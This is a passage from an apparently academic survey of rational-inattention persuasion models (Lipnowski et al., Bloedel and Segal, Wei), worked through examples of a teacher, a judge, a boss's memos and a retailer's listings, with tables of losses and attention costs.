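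The agent decides how much to learn and what to learn about. With two states, the second choice is trivial because all information helps to separate the same pair. With three states, Lipnowski and colleagues explain, the principal may want to limit how the agent can garble the information she supplies, so that he concentrates on the more relevant distinctions.

This differs from the information overload in Persson (2013), where a provider with something to hide may overload a decision-maker on purpose so that the important facts escape notice. Here, adding irrelevant material to the judge's file would achieve nothing, because he can skip it without using any attention. The alibi displaces the forensic evidence because the alibi is useful, so a principal who removed only irrelevant material would leave it in.

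Withholding the alibi can lower the judge's material payoff if the principal misjudges his cost of attention. Suppose she believes that reading the forensic evidence costs him 0.2 when it really costs him 0.4. Without the alibis, he reads none of the forensic evidence and acquits everyone, and his material payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

### Problems with many states where full disclosure is still best

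The theorem does not determine whether full disclosure is best for a principal who faces one particular problem with three or more states. In many such problems, she should disclose everything.

Full disclosure is most clearly best when the attention cost is low enough that the agent learns the whole state, because his decisions are then as good as they can be. In the exam example this happens when κ, the constant that multiplies the squared distance, is at most ½. With a mutual-information cost he always stops short of certainty, however low the cost, so some mistakes remain that the principal could try to reduce. Her gain from withholding information cannot exceed her loss from those mistakes. If an agent's decisions are right 99% of the time under full disclosure, withholding information can raise that figure by at most one percentage point.

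Full disclosure can also be optimal when the cost of attention is very high. In the exam example, when κ is above 2, the student learns nothing whatever the teacher supplies, so the complete lesson is as good as any other. The example of the judge and the alibis has no such threshold, because the judge always has a free shortcut that the principal can take away.

A third case does not depend on the cost of attention. Suppose a patient could have any of ten diseases, and the doctor has one test, which comes out positive or negative. The most she can disclose is the result. Whatever she tells him, his belief lies on the line between the posteriors that the two results would give him, so the two-state proof works along that line and she should disclose the result. The proof depends on the number of different things the principal could report, which here is two.

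### What counts as one issue

In the abstract of *Attention Management*, Lipnowski and colleagues state that full disclosure is sure to be best if and only if the environment "comprises one issue". When there are several issues, the principal may withhold some information to draw the agent's attention elsewhere. Their later paper defines issues as dimensions of information. A belief over N states has N − 1 dimensions, so a belief over two states has only one. They therefore reinterpret the theorem as showing that managing attention can help only when the agent's beliefs have more than one dimension.

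The theorem's notion of a single issue is narrower than the ordinary one, because it allows only two possible states. "How many customers will come tomorrow?" is a single question, but it counts as many issues because many numbers are possible. The student's exam question has one answer but counts as two-dimensional. The judge has to decide only whether the defendant is guilty, which most people would call one issue, but once the file contains alibis there are three states and withholding information can help. Two separate yes-or-no questions make four states and therefore three dimensions, because whether the two answers tend to go together is also something to learn.

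So full disclosure is not necessarily safe even when the agent faces a single question, or a single yes-or-no decision. The principal also has to check whether the agent could use any other fact in the material as a shortcut. The two-state case is rare in practice and is mainly useful for showing where the problem comes from.

Bloedel and Segal reach a parallel conclusion for an agent who must exert effort to decode the principal's messages. Full disclosure is always optimal with two states, but with three or more it may not be, even when the agent has only two actions. They attribute the difference to multi-tasking, in which a worker divides his effort among several jobs and may neglect the one his employer values most. That term describes the judge better than "several issues" does, because he has one question to answer and two ways of working on it, neither of which takes effort from the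 principal.

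## The optimal policy in a three-state example

Withholding information can help the principal when there are three or more states, but working out what to withhold is hard in general because the agent must prefer reading the whole policy to every garbling of it. In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski and colleagues choose a payoff and an attention cost that reduce this comparison to a few inequalities. They solve the exam example for every prior and every level of attention cost.

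### The quadratic model

The state θ is −1 if the correct answer to an exam question is "false", 0 if it is "uncertain" and 1 if it is "true". The student can explain his answer, so his response a can be any number from −1 to 1, and he loses (a − θ)² marks. The same model fits a health official who tells the public whether an epidemic is over (−1), still evolving (0) or breaking out (1).

The student's best response is the average of θ under his belief. If he assigns probability 2/3 to "true" and 1/3 to "uncertain", he responds 2/3. He then loses 1/9 of a mark when the answer is "true" and 4/9 when it is "uncertain", so his average loss is 2/9, which is the variance of θ under his belief.

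In the rest of this example, the three answers are equally likely unless stated otherwise. A student who learns nothing responds 0 to every question and loses 2/3 of a mark on average. If he studies, his average loss falls by the variance of his responses, so the teacher wants those responses to vary as much as possible.

The attention cost is κ times the average squared distance between posterior and prior. Learning that an answer is "true" raises its probability from 1/3 to 1 and lowers the other two from 1/3 to 0, so the squared distance is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. The student's attention cost of reading a complete lesson in full is therefore 2κ/3.

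### When two messages are worth telling apart

Suppose the teacher's policy includes two messages with frequencies p and p′. The first leads to belief b and response a, and the second leads to belief b′ and response a′. The student could save effort by reading carelessly and treating the two messages as one. He would then give the same response to both, and his average loss would rise by

pp′/(p + p′) × (a − a′)².

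His attention cost would fall by

pp′/(p + p′) × κ‖b − b′‖²,

where ‖b − b′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two lists of probabilities. The first factor is the same in both expressions, so the frequencies of the messages do not matter. He keeps the messages apart if

|a − a′| ≥ √κ ‖b − b′‖.

Lipnowski and colleagues call the left side the choice distance, which measures how much the agent's response changes, and the right side the psychological distance, which measures how much effort the distinction takes.

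In a complete lesson, the student responds to "true" with 1 and to "false" with −1, so their choice distance is 2. The choice distance between "true" and "uncertain" is only 1, but the psychological distance is √(2κ) for both pairs. The student is therefore willing to separate "true" from "false" if κ is at most 2, but "true" from "uncertain" only if κ is at most 1/2.

He also has no reason to distinguish two messages only partly. Along the line between two beliefs, his net payoff is quadratic, so it bends upwards everywhere or downwards everywhere. If it bends upwards, he prefers to move all the way to the two ends, and if it bends downwards, he prefers to stay at the average. The judge with an entropy cost, by contrast, stopped partway, at 0.1 and 0.9.

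### Why it is enough to check neighbours

A policy with three messages has infinitely many garblings, but the teacher only has to make two comparisons. She orders the messages by the response they lead to and applies the distance test to each neighbouring pair. If both pairs pass, the student reads everything. Testing neighbouring pairs is also enough for any number of messages, provided that the policy cannot be split into simpler ones. The teacher only needs to consider policies of this kind.

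Suppose the responses are a₁ < a₂ < a₃, and the pairs 1–2 and 2–3 both pass. The choice distance between messages 1 and 3 is the sum of the other two choice distances, because the responses lie in order on a line. The psychological distance between messages 1 and 3 is at most the sum of the other two psychological distances, by the triangle inequality. So the pair 1–3 also passes.

The second part shows that no garbling can beat full attention when every pair passes. Any garbling sometimes leaves the student with a belief that blends two or more of the original ones. He could split this belief in two by learning a little more about what separates two of the messages in the blend. His net payoff is convex in that direction, and in the quadratic model it is convex along every parallel line, so the split doesn't lower it. He can keep splitting until no blended beliefs remain, at which point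 his attention is full.

With three states, the test becomes a limit on a slope. Let z be the probability that the student gives to "uncertain". If his response is a, he must give "true" a probability of (1 − z + a)/2 and "false" a probability of (1 − z − a)/2. If two messages differ by Δa in the response and by Δz in the probability of "uncertain", the squared distance between their beliefs is (Δa² + 3Δz²)/2. Substituting this into the test gives

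|Δz| ≤ s |Δa|, where s = √((2 − κ)/(3κ)).

The number s falls from 1 when κ = 1/2 to about 0.71 when κ = 0.8, 1/3 when κ = 3/2 and 0 when κ = 2. As attention becomes more costly, the teacher can tell the student less about whether a question is uncertain for each unit of difference in his responses.

### What the student does with the complete lesson

Suppose κ = 0.8 and the teacher discloses everything. The psychological distance between any two answers is 1.26. The student separates "true" from "false", which have a choice distance of 2, but doesn't find it worthwhile to separate either from "uncertain".

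In effect, he labels each uncertain question "true" or "false" at random. If he labeled them all "true", he would learn something about which questions are uncertain, and he would rather save that effort. After either message, the probability of "uncertain" is still 1/3, so he responds 2/3 or −2/3. He loses 1/9 of a mark on questions with a definite answer and 4/9 on uncertain ones, an average of 0.222. That is 0.444 less than he would lose by learning nothing, and subtracting his attention cost of 0.178 leaves a net gain of 0.267.

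He responds the same way for every κ between 1/2 and 2. At κ = 1/2 he is indifferent between this response and learning everything, and he learns everything because the teacher prefers it. As κ rises above 1/2, his average loss jumps from 0 to 0.222.

### Narrowing the search

The teacher can rule out most alternatives to the complete lesson without calculation. The distance test depends only on the directions in which neighbouring beliefs differ. If she can move the beliefs further apart without changing these directions, the student will still read everything and his responses will vary more, so the original policy was not optimal. In particular, the messages that lead to the highest and lowest responses under an optimal policy must each rule out at least one answer.

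She should also never send a message that rules out "uncertain" but leaves both "true" and "false" possible. She could get the same responses from messages that differ less in the probability they give to "uncertain". Those messages would pass the test by a margin, so she could then spread them further apart.

Lipnowski and colleagues show that this leaves two ways of distorting the truth. The teacher can downplay, by reporting some true and false answers as uncertain, or exaggerate, by reporting each uncertain answer as either true or false. In both cases, the teacher reports all other answers correctly. Which is better depends on κ.

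### Downplaying when attention is fairly cheap

At κ = 0.8, the best lesson reports about 21% of true and false answers as uncertain. When the student hears "true" or "false", he can be sure of it. He hears "uncertain" for 47% of questions, and 71% of these really are uncertain, while the rest are evenly divided between true and false. He responds 0 to all of them, so he loses a whole mark on each one that is true or false. Two-thirds of all answers are true or false, and he loses a mark on about 21% of those, so his average loss is 0.138 instead of 0.222.

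He is now willing to read everything because the teacher has made "uncertain" less different from its neighbours. The choice distance between "true" and "uncertain" is still 1, but the psychological distance has fallen from 1.26 to 1. If she downplayed the difference less, he would again ignore it, and if she downplayed it more, he would lose marks for no benefit.

The new lesson also removes the garbling that he liked best. From the complete lesson, he could leave the probability of "uncertain" at 1/3 and still respond 2/3 or −2/3. With the new lesson, the same garbling only lets him respond 0.53 or −0.53, because the lesson mixes some true and false answers in with the uncertain ones. This is worth 0.168 to him after the attention cost, exactly as much as reading the whole lesson. Like Szalay's ban on compromise actions, this obstacle to hedging helps the principal at intermediate costs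 of information.

The teacher gains most when κ is only slightly above 1/2. At κ = 0.6, she has to downplay only 7% of true and false answers, and the average loss falls from 0.222 to 0.045. The share she has to downplay rises quickly with κ. At κ = 1 it would be 37%, and the student would lose 0.244 marks on average, more than with the complete lesson.

### Exaggerating when attention is more costly

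Suppose instead that the teacher reports every uncertain answer as true. The student hears "false" only when the answer is false, so he responds −1. When he hears "true", the answer is equally likely to be true or uncertain, so he responds 1/2 and loses a quarter of a mark. This happens for two questions in three, so his average loss is 1/6, or about 0.167.

Lipnowski and colleagues call this maximal exaggeration. The student reads the whole lesson at any κ up to 3/2, because the psychological distance between the two messages, √(3κ/2), is then no greater than the choice distance, 3/2.

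With maximal exaggeration, the student's average loss does not depend on κ, whereas with downplaying it rises with κ. The two losses are equal at κ = 6/7, when the teacher who downplays must report a quarter of true and false answers as uncertain. The student then loses a whole mark on one question in six, compared with a quarter of a mark on four questions in six under maximal exaggeration. Downplaying therefore gives the lower average loss until κ reaches 6/7, after which maximal exaggeration does.

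The teacher never gains by compromising between the two lessons, because the average loss changes linearly along a range of policies that leads gradually from one to the other. As κ passes 6/7, the best policy therefore switches abruptly from hiding extreme answers to reporting too many of them.

The student who had the complete lesson also mixed the uncertain questions with the others, but he divided them evenly between "true" and "false", which left him unsure about every question. Exaggeration helps because the teacher puts all the uncertain questions on one side, so the student can be certain about the other.

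When the prior is not symmetric, she should group the uncertain answers with the less common of the two extremes. Suppose that half of the answers are true, a third are uncertain and a sixth are false. The student's average loss is 0.111 if he cannot tell uncertain answers from false ones, compared with 0.200 if he cannot tell uncertain answers from true ones.

### Partial exaggeration, then silence

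When κ is above 3/2, the student would ignore a lesson that reports every uncertain answer as true. The message in such a lesson depends partly on whether the question is uncertain, and learning this now takes too much attention. The teacher can weaken this dependence by reporting some of the uncertain answers as false. At κ = 1.75, she should report 17% of them as false. The student then responds with −0.85 or 0.55, and his average loss is 0.200.

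At this point, the marks the lesson saves him equal his attention cost, so he is just willing to read it. The complete lesson would have given him a net gain of 0.056.

As κ approaches 2, the teacher divides the uncertain answers more and more evenly, until the best lesson matches what the student would learn from the complete one. When κ is above 2, the student ignores every lesson, so the teacher might as well provide none.

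The table gives the best lesson at several levels of κ. The student's net gain is the marks he saves compared with learning nothing, minus his attention cost.

| κ | Best lesson | Average loss, complete lesson | Average loss, best lesson | Net gain, complete lesson | Net gain, best lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Complete | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | Downplay 7% of true and false answers | 0.222 | 0.045 | 0.311 | 0.271 |
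| 0.8 | Downplay 21% | 0.222 | 0.138 | 0.267 | 0.168 |
| 1 | Report all uncertain answers as true | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| 1.75 | Report uncertain answers as true (83%) or false (17%) | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Above 2 | Any, including none | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the teacher gains from withholding information whenever the student would learn only part of the complete lesson. This is not true in general, as the two-state example of the judge showed.

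The thresholds of 1/2 and 2 do not depend on the prior, but 6/7 and 3/2 do. If 80% of answers are uncertain and the rest are evenly divided, the teacher switches to exaggeration at 0.58 and has to start dividing the uncertain answers at 0.68. If only 10% are uncertain, the two thresholds are 1.05 and 1.94. Downplaying works by hiding definite answers among uncertain ones, so when more answers are uncertain, she has to hide more definite ones to make the student read.

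### What the student pays for better marks

The teacher succeeds because the student puts in more effort. At κ = 0.8, the downplayed lesson saves the student 0.084 marks compared with the complete one, but his attention cost roughly doubles, from 0.178 to 0.361, so his net gain falls from 0.267 to 0.168.

| Lesson at κ = 0.8 | Average loss | Attention cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
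| Complete | 0.222 | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| Downplay 21% of true and false answers | 0.138 | 0.361 | 0.168 |
| Report all uncertain answers as true | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.233 |

So far, the teacher has given the student's effort no weight. Suppose she counts a fraction w of his attention cost as her own loss. Her total loss is then 0.222 + 0.178w with the complete lesson and 0.138 + 0.361w with the downplayed one. These are equal at about w = 0.46, so she prefers disclosing everything to downplaying if she gives his effort more than about 46% of the weight she gives his marks.

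Maximal exaggeration gives her a loss of 0.167 + 0.267w, where w is the weight she puts on the student's effort. Of these three lessons, downplaying is best when w is below 0.30, exaggeration is best when w is between 0.30 and 0.625, and the complete lesson is best when w is above 0.625.

At κ = 0.8, no lesson is better for the teacher than the complete one once w exceeds 0.625. A teacher who puts weight w on the student's effort ranks information policies as a student with an attention cost of wκ would. For any such cost between 1/2 and 2, the best policy is the one with responses of 2/3 and −2/3, which the actual student already chooses from the complete lesson. So when κ is between 1/2 and 2, she should disclose everything if w is at least 1/(2κ). This threshold falls as κ rises, to 0.5 at κ = 1 and 0.33 at κ = 3/2.

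The same calculation shows when the teacher could compensate the student out of her gain. At κ = 0.8, downplaying raises her payoff by 0.084 and lowers his by 0.099, so she could not. Maximal exaggeration raises her payoff by 0.056 and lowers his by 0.033, so she could. Adding their payoffs is equivalent to setting w = 1/2, since the marks then count twice and the effort once. Withholding can therefore raise the total only if κ is below 1. At κ = 1, maximal exaggeration raises her payoff by exactly as much as it lowers his.

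### If the teacher misjudges the cost

The downplayed lesson leaves the student indifferent between reading all of it and reading less, so a small error about κ can greatly increase his loss. Suppose the teacher plans for κ = 0.8 when it is 0.85. The student then ignores whether a question is uncertain and can respond only with 0.53 or −0.53. His average loss is 0.387, compared with 0.222 under the complete lesson.

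The teacher can protect herself by downplaying a little more than she thinks she needs to. Maximal exaggeration is safer still, because its average loss is 0.167 at any κ up to 3/2. At κ = 0.8, this is only 0.029 marks worse than the best lesson. A teacher who knows only that κ is between 0.6 and 1.4 has good reason to choose maximal exaggeration, even though downplaying is better over part of that range.

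### What depends on the quadratic form

Lipnowski and colleagues chose the quadratic form mainly because it makes the problem solvable. They also argue that it isolates the effects that arise only when there are several issues. The agent's willingness to tell two beliefs apart depends only on the direction in which they differ, so these effects all come from the trade-off between directions.

Some of the results are specific to this functional form. The student's average loss jumps from 0 when κ goes above 1/2 because the curvature of his net payoff is constant along a line. With a mutual-information cost, the loss would never be 0. The idea of making it harder to hedge carries over. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski and colleagues give an example with an entropy-based cost in which a policy that does this is better than full disclosure, though they do not find the best policy.

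The assumption that any two answers are equally hard to tell apart is also questionable. When states have a natural order, neighbouring ones are often harder to distinguish than distant ones. Hébert and Woodford (2020) derive a family of posterior-separable costs that account for this, and find that they accurately predict behaviour in perceptual experiments.

The squared distance between two beliefs in the quadratic cost is the sum of Δa²/2, which depends on the response, and 3Δz²/2, which depends on the probability of "uncertain". To see what difference this could make, suppose we double the second term, so that it now takes more effort to tell "true" from "uncertain" than "true" from "false". The teacher's problem has the same form as before, with a smaller s for each κ, so the four policies follow in the same order. But the thresholds are now 0.29, 0.55, 1.2 and 2 instead of 0.5, 0.86,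 1.5 and 2. The student gives up on the complete lesson at a lower attention cost, so the teacher has reason to withhold information over a wider range.

The neighbour test still works when some distinctions are weighted more heavily than others. The proof in the paper's appendix covers any finite number of states on a line. It requires only that the net payoff is quadratic in the belief and that a detour is never shorter, in psychological distance, than the straight path. Both conditions still hold with the new weights. The full solution, however, covers only three evenly spaced states. With five possible answers, the teacher could still check any five-message lesson with four comparisons, but Lipnowski and colleagues do not work out which lesson is best or whether it would still downplay or exaggerate.

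## When the agent pays to decode the message

In the exam example, the student's attention cost depends only on how much he learns about the correct answers. If his teacher reports some true answers as uncertain, the lesson takes him less effort because he learns less from it. In *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021), the agent's cost instead comes from working out the principal's message. The order of moves is the same.

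### Learning the state and learning the message

Write S for the state, X for the message and M for the agent's perception of the message. His attention cost is λ times the mutual information between X and M, which Bloedel and Segal split into two parts:

I(X; M) = I(S; M) + I(X; M | S).

The first part measures how much information the agent's perception contains about the state. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model with a mutual-information cost, the agent's attention cost depends only on this part. The second part measures how much information his perception contains about the message beyond what the state determines. It is zero if the state determines the message, and it can be positive if the message has a random element.

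The judge's digest, with posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, has such an element. A guilty defendant gets an incriminating digest with probability 3/4. Reading the digest without error takes 0.562 units of information, of which 0.286 are about guilt and 0.276 are about whether the digest is wrong.

Lipnowski and colleagues consider their own cost better suited to an agent who processes available data, and the decoding cost better suited to direct communication. Bloedel and Segal call these two cases "delegated information acquisition" and "communication". When a manager can query a database, his effort depends roughly on the questions he asks, so the first cost fits. A stack of survey forms takes the same effort to read whether or not the respondents are typical, so the decoding cost fits better.

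Under the decoding cost, adding noise to a message never reduces the cost of using it. The agent can form any perception he could get from a noisy message by starting from an exact report of the state and adding the noise himself, and he then pays only for what the perception reveals about the state. Full disclosure therefore still gives him his highest net payoff.

### Why a recommendation is not enough

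In ordinary persuasion models, the principal can replace any message with a recommendation of the action it would lead to, and the agent will follow it. Bloedel and Segal call this the obedience principle. The reduction to incentive-compatible policies extends this principle to an agent who bears a cost of learning the state, which is why the judge with that cost reads all of his digest.

If the agent pays to decode the digest, he does not follow it to the letter. Doing so would make him right 90% of the time, but reading it would cost him 0.455 × 0.562 = 0.256, for a net payoff of 0.644. He could get 0.700 by acquitting everyone without reading it. He does best by skimming the digest and convicting in only half of the cases in which it incriminates the defendant. He is then right 78% of the time, compared with 90% when he has the full file. The digest already omits as much detail as he would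 choose to ignore in the full file, and he loses more by skimming it.

An agent with this attention cost always misreads some messages, however simple they are, because removing the last bit of doubt takes more attention than it is worth. The principal must therefore consider which mistakes the agent will make and how much they will matter.

### Which cases to reveal and which to pool

Bloedel and Segal solve this problem for an agent with two actions and any number of states. The state is the net benefit of acting, which can be positive or negative, and not acting yields zero. A message matters only through the expected benefit x that it implies. In one of their motivating examples, an employee can give the boss every detail or only an executive summary.

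Suppose that proposals are worth −6, −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 or 6 to the firm, all equally likely. An assistant knows the value of each proposal and writes a memo about it, and the boss approves or rejects. She wants good decisions and ignores his reading time. With λ = 1, the boss's best way of reading follows a standard formula for mutual-information costs:

probability of approval = P e^(x/λ) / (1 − P + P e^(x/λ)),

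where P is how often he approves overall. If the memo treats good and bad proposals alike, P is 1/2, and he decides wrongly with probability 1/(1 + e^(|x|/λ)). The absolute value |x| is the stakes, or what a wrong decision costs. He makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher.

The table compares three memos. The average loss is the shortfall from perfect decisions, which would be worth 1.417 per proposal.

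| Memo | Wrong decisions at stakes 0.5 / 2 / 6 | Average loss | Attention cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 38% / 12% / 0.2% | 0.147 | 0.345 | 0.925 |
| Exact value at stakes 0.5, otherwise "clear yes" or "clear no" | 38% / 1.8% / 1.8% | 0.111 | 0.412 | 0.894 |
| "Yes" or "no" only | 5.6% / 5.6% / 5.6% | 0.157 | 0.479 | 0.781 |

When the boss can see the exact value, he makes almost no mistakes on the largest proposals. His mistakes on medium proposals lose the firm the most, because he gets 12% of them wrong and each mistake loses 2. The second memo hides the difference by calling both medium and large proposals a "clear yes". A "clear yes" is worth 4 on average, so he reads it as carefully as he would read a proposal he knew to be worth 4. Mistakes on medium proposals fall from 12% to 1.8%, while those on large ones rise from 0.2% to 1.8%, and the firm gains on balance.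 Pooling the two also leads the boss to use more attention in total.

If the assistant pools the small proposals too, the average loss is higher than if she had told the boss everything. A "yes" is then worth only 2.83 on average, and he misreads three times as many memos about large proposals as he does under the second memo. He becomes much more accurate on proposals that hardly matter.

These numbers follow from the shape of the expected loss from a message, |x|/(1 + e^(|x|/λ)). The loss starts at zero, peaks at stakes of about 1.3λ and then declines towards zero. The curve bends downwards up to about 2.4λ, so averaging two messages in that range raises the expected loss. Beyond that it bends upwards, and averaging lowers the loss. The principal therefore reveals low-stakes states and pools the rest. The pool can include states below 2.4λ because pooling a medium-stakes state with a high-stakes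 one can greatly reduce the expected loss. The second memo in the table is the best of those that treat good and bad proposals alike.

In general, P changes with the policy, so when the principal rewrites one message, the agent's responses to every message change. Bloedel and Segal handle this with a first-order approach, which replaces the agent's choice of how to read with the condition that no small change in his reading would help him.

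When the assistant moves from the exact memo to the best one, the boss loses 0.031 in net payoff and the assistant gains 0.036. She could therefore compensate him and still be 0.005 better off.

### One result in three wordings

Descriptions of this result seem to contradict each other. According to the 2021 abstract, the principal pools intermediate- and high-stakes states and reveals low-stakes ones. In Bloedel's later summary, the principal withholds information about "extreme" states and provides full information about "intermediate" ones. Bloedel and Segal's 2019 slides state only that simple messages focus the agent's attention and minimise his mistakes.

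The abstract and the summary use "intermediate" on different scales. The summary orders states from very bad to very good, so the intermediate ones are near zero, where the choice hardly matters. The abstract ranks states by their stakes, which puts those near zero at the bottom. In the boss's case, proposals worth 0.5 and −0.5 are intermediate in value but low in stakes, and the assistant reveals them. Proposals worth 2 and −2 are intermediate in stakes, and she pools them with the extremes. The simple messages in the slides are the "clear yes" and the "clear no".

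In practice, according to the summary, the principal gives a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise lets the agent learn for himself. The gain, again according to the summary, comes from closer attention to "medium-stakes" states, as it does for the boss.

### Costlier attention calls for more detail

Bloedel and Segal find that higher attention costs tend to make the best policy more informative. The average losses from the same three memos at other values of λ show why a busier boss should not get a shorter memo.

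| λ | Exact value | Exact value only at stakes 0.5 | "Yes" or "no" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.147 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.391 | 0.553 |

At λ = 0.5 the boss reads a "yes" or "no" almost perfectly, and information about the stakes would only give him a reason to be careless with small proposals. At λ = 2 he will make many mistakes whatever message he receives, so the assistant does best to tell him the exact value, so that most of his mistakes are on proposals where they do little harm. In the exam example the teacher did the opposite, going from three messages to two as the cost of attention rose.

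The example has only three levels of stakes, and the tendency does not hold in every case, as the word "tend" in the abstract implies. Still, the executive summary suits the boss who would have read most of the report.

### The same decision under two kinds of cost

The three memos involve no randomness, so the boss responds to each in the same way whether he pays to learn about the proposal or to decode the memo. His response to a fourth memo depends on which he pays for. This memo says only "yes" or "no", but the assistant deliberately gives the wrong recommendation for a randomly chosen one in four of the small proposals, one in twenty of the medium ones and one in a hundred of the large ones.

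| Memo (λ = 1) | Average loss if he pays to learn the state | Average loss if he pays to decode the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Exact value at stakes 0.5, otherwise "clear yes" or "clear no" | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| "Yes" or "no", always correct | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| "Yes" or "no", with deliberate errors | 0.095 | 0.271 |

A boss whose attention cost depends on how much he learns about the state follows all the flawed recommendations. They contain 0.421 units of information about the proposals, and following them gives him a net payoff of 0.901, more than he could get by skimming. If the recommendations were always correct, he would find them too much to take in and would skim them, making mistakes on large proposals as often as on small ones. By building in the errors herself, the assistant puts most of them on proposals where a mistake does little harm.

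If the boss must use his own attention to decode the memo, reading the flawed recommendations perfectly would require him to process 0.693 units of information, of which 0.272 concern the assistant's random errors. He skims instead, and departs from about 7% of the recommendations, in addition to the errors already in them. He processes 0.449 units, of which 0.159 concern her errors and do not improve his decisions.

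The fourth memo is the best of the four under one cost and the worst under the other, although the proposals, the boss's payoffs and the cost per unit of information are the same. A principal who wants to add noise, as the teacher does when she downplays some answers, needs to know which cost the agent faces. If she is unsure, policies that group states without randomness are safer. In this example, the boss gains nothing from noise under the decoding cost, and she loses only 0.016 by avoiding it under the other.

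### When the principal cannot commit

The best memo depends on the assistant sticking to her own rule. If she reports the value of a proposal worth 0.5, the boss approves it with 62% probability. If she writes "clear yes" instead, the probability is 98%. She wants the proposal approved and does not count his effort, so she would like to exaggerate.

The boss can foresee this, and if he expects every good proposal to come with a "clear yes", the phrase means no more than "yes". Bloedel and Segal show that without commitment the principal can convey at most the sign of the state, that is, which action is right. She can't credibly say more, because she would send the message most likely to get approval for every good proposal and the one most likely to get rejection for every bad one.

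At λ = 1 this raises the average loss from 0.111 to 0.157, which is worse than if the boss saw the exact values. At λ = 2 the loss rises from 0.347 to 0.553. At λ = 0.5 the assistant loses nothing, because a bare recommendation was already her best memo. In this example, commitment is worth more to her the less attentive her boss is.

Unlike the teacher with the reduced notes, who was tempted to say more than she had planned, the assistant is tempted to overstate the values she reports, even though she and the boss agree about every proposal. A rule requiring her to copy the values of small proposals from the firm's accounts would prevent this, as long as she could not also decide which proposals count as small.

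### Principals who want the agent to act

Bloedel and Segal also let the principal care about the action itself. Her payoff is a constant α if the agent acts, plus β times his material payoff. She is the assistant when α = 0, and when β = 0 she wants him to act whatever the state, as the prosecutor wants convictions.

When attention was free, the prosecutor got a 60% conviction rate with incriminating reports that left the judge's probability of guilt at exactly 0.5. If decoding the reports takes effort, the judge does not read them, because a report that leaves him indifferent between convicting and acquitting cannot improve his verdict. He therefore acquits everyone. To get any convictions, the prosecutor has to make the reports informative enough to be worth the judge's effort.

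With λ = 0.25, the prosecutor's best policy raises the judge's posterior after an incriminating report to 0.81 and gets convictions in 32% of cases, compared with 29% under full disclosure. At the judge's usual λ of 0.455, she can do no better than full disclosure, which gets convictions in 25% of cases. The judge's payoff is then 0.770 net of attention costs, higher than the 0.700 he gets when reading takes no effort and the prosecutor doesn't need to earn his attention.

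With more than two states, a principal who wants the agent to act can also use detail to distract him. Suppose a product, net of its price, is worth 4 to a customer half the time, −2 a quarter of the time and −6 a quarter of the time. The retailer earns the same from every sale. The law forbids her to describe a bad product as a good one, so she can only choose how much to say about the bad ones. The customer's λ is 1.

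If the listing says only "recommended" or "not recommended", the buyer buys 1.8% of the bad products. If it also distinguishes slightly bad products from terrible ones, he buys 6.6% of the bad products, including 13% of the slightly bad ones, and sales rise from 50% to 52.5%. He took care not to miss the single warning because it covered some terrible products. With the detailed listing, he can be less careful about the slightly bad ones.

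With the detailed listing, the customer's material payoff falls from 1.928 to 1.898, but his net payoff rises from 1.325 to 1.349 because he reads less. He would therefore choose that listing himself. As in the teacher case, whether the retailer has harmed him depends on whether his effort counts. Bloedel says that a retailer who maximises revenue does best to disclose detail that makes customers more likely to mistakenly buy low-quality products.

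The assistant and the retailer both rely on people paying more attention when they think more is at stake. The assistant makes her boss careful with medium proposals by hiding how much is at stake, while the retailer makes her customer careless with slightly bad products by revealing how little is at stake. A long, accurate product page therefore does not show that the retailer wants the customer to choose well.

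### When wording matters

In all these examples, only the probabilities behind a message matter. The boss responds the same way whether the assistant writes "yes" and "no" or scores proposals 51 and 49, because mutual information depends on how often each message occurs, not on how similar two messages look. For the same reason, two messages that imply the same expected benefit can be treated as one.

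People confuse 51 and 49 more easily than "yes" and "no". *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) derives an alternative cost from the effort of identifying the state through a series of yes-or-no questions. If some messages are harder to tell apart than others, an agent who bears the cost of decoding them will respond to their form, which the principal can choose.

Bloedel gives the example of a retailer who changes only the colour or font of a product description. He writes that, depending on the attention cost, the principal may want to make her language simpler or more complex without changing the information it conveys.

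A helpful principal has an obvious reason to simplify her message, but she may also have a reason to complicate it. For example, the principal who removed the alibis so that the judge would read the forensic evidence could instead leave them in the file but make them hard to find, so that checking for one lowers his payoff by k. Checking only for an alibi is then worth 0.9 − k to him, and reading the forensic evidence is still worth 0.8. If k is above 0.1, he reads the forensic evidence and every verdict is just, even though the principal has removed nothing from the file.

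Requiring full disclosure to protect the agent would not prevent this, because the retailer could comply and still describe a product's drawbacks in language that few customers will work through.

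## When the principal wants a particular choice

Many principals care more about which choice the agent makes than about whether he chooses well. A seller wants a sale, a lobbyist wants a vote, and the prosecutor wants a conviction. Like the prosecutor facing an inattentive judge, such a principal has to provide information useful enough to be worth the agent's attention. How useful it must be depends on the agent's other sources of information and on what the principal knows about him.

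### A seller and a buyer who may skim

Suppose a product suits a buyer with probability 0.3. His material payoff from buying is 1 if it suits him and −1 if it doesn't, and his payoff from not buying is 0. At posterior p, buying is worth 2p − 1 to him. The judge gains the same amount by convicting instead of acquitting, so the judge and the buyer read in the same way. The seller earns the same from every sale.

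*Persuasion under costly learning* (Wei 2021) studies a seller and buyer like these, with two states and two actions. The seller chooses an information policy. The buyer then chooses any garbling of it and bears the attention cost of what he learns about the product, as the agent does in Lipnowski and colleagues' model.

If reading took no effort, the seller would do what the prosecutor did. She would recommend every suitable product and three in seven unsuitable ones, and the buyer would buy 60% of the time. But if reading took any effort, he would ignore these recommendations, as the judge ignored the prosecutor's reports.

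To see how good her recommendations have to be, write y for the buyer's posterior when he reads a recommendation and x for his posterior when he doesn't. He can save effort by overlooking some of the recommendations. Each one he overlooks loses him 2y − 1, the value of the purchase he would have made. With a mutual-information cost, it also saves him

λ[y ln(y/x) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − x))].
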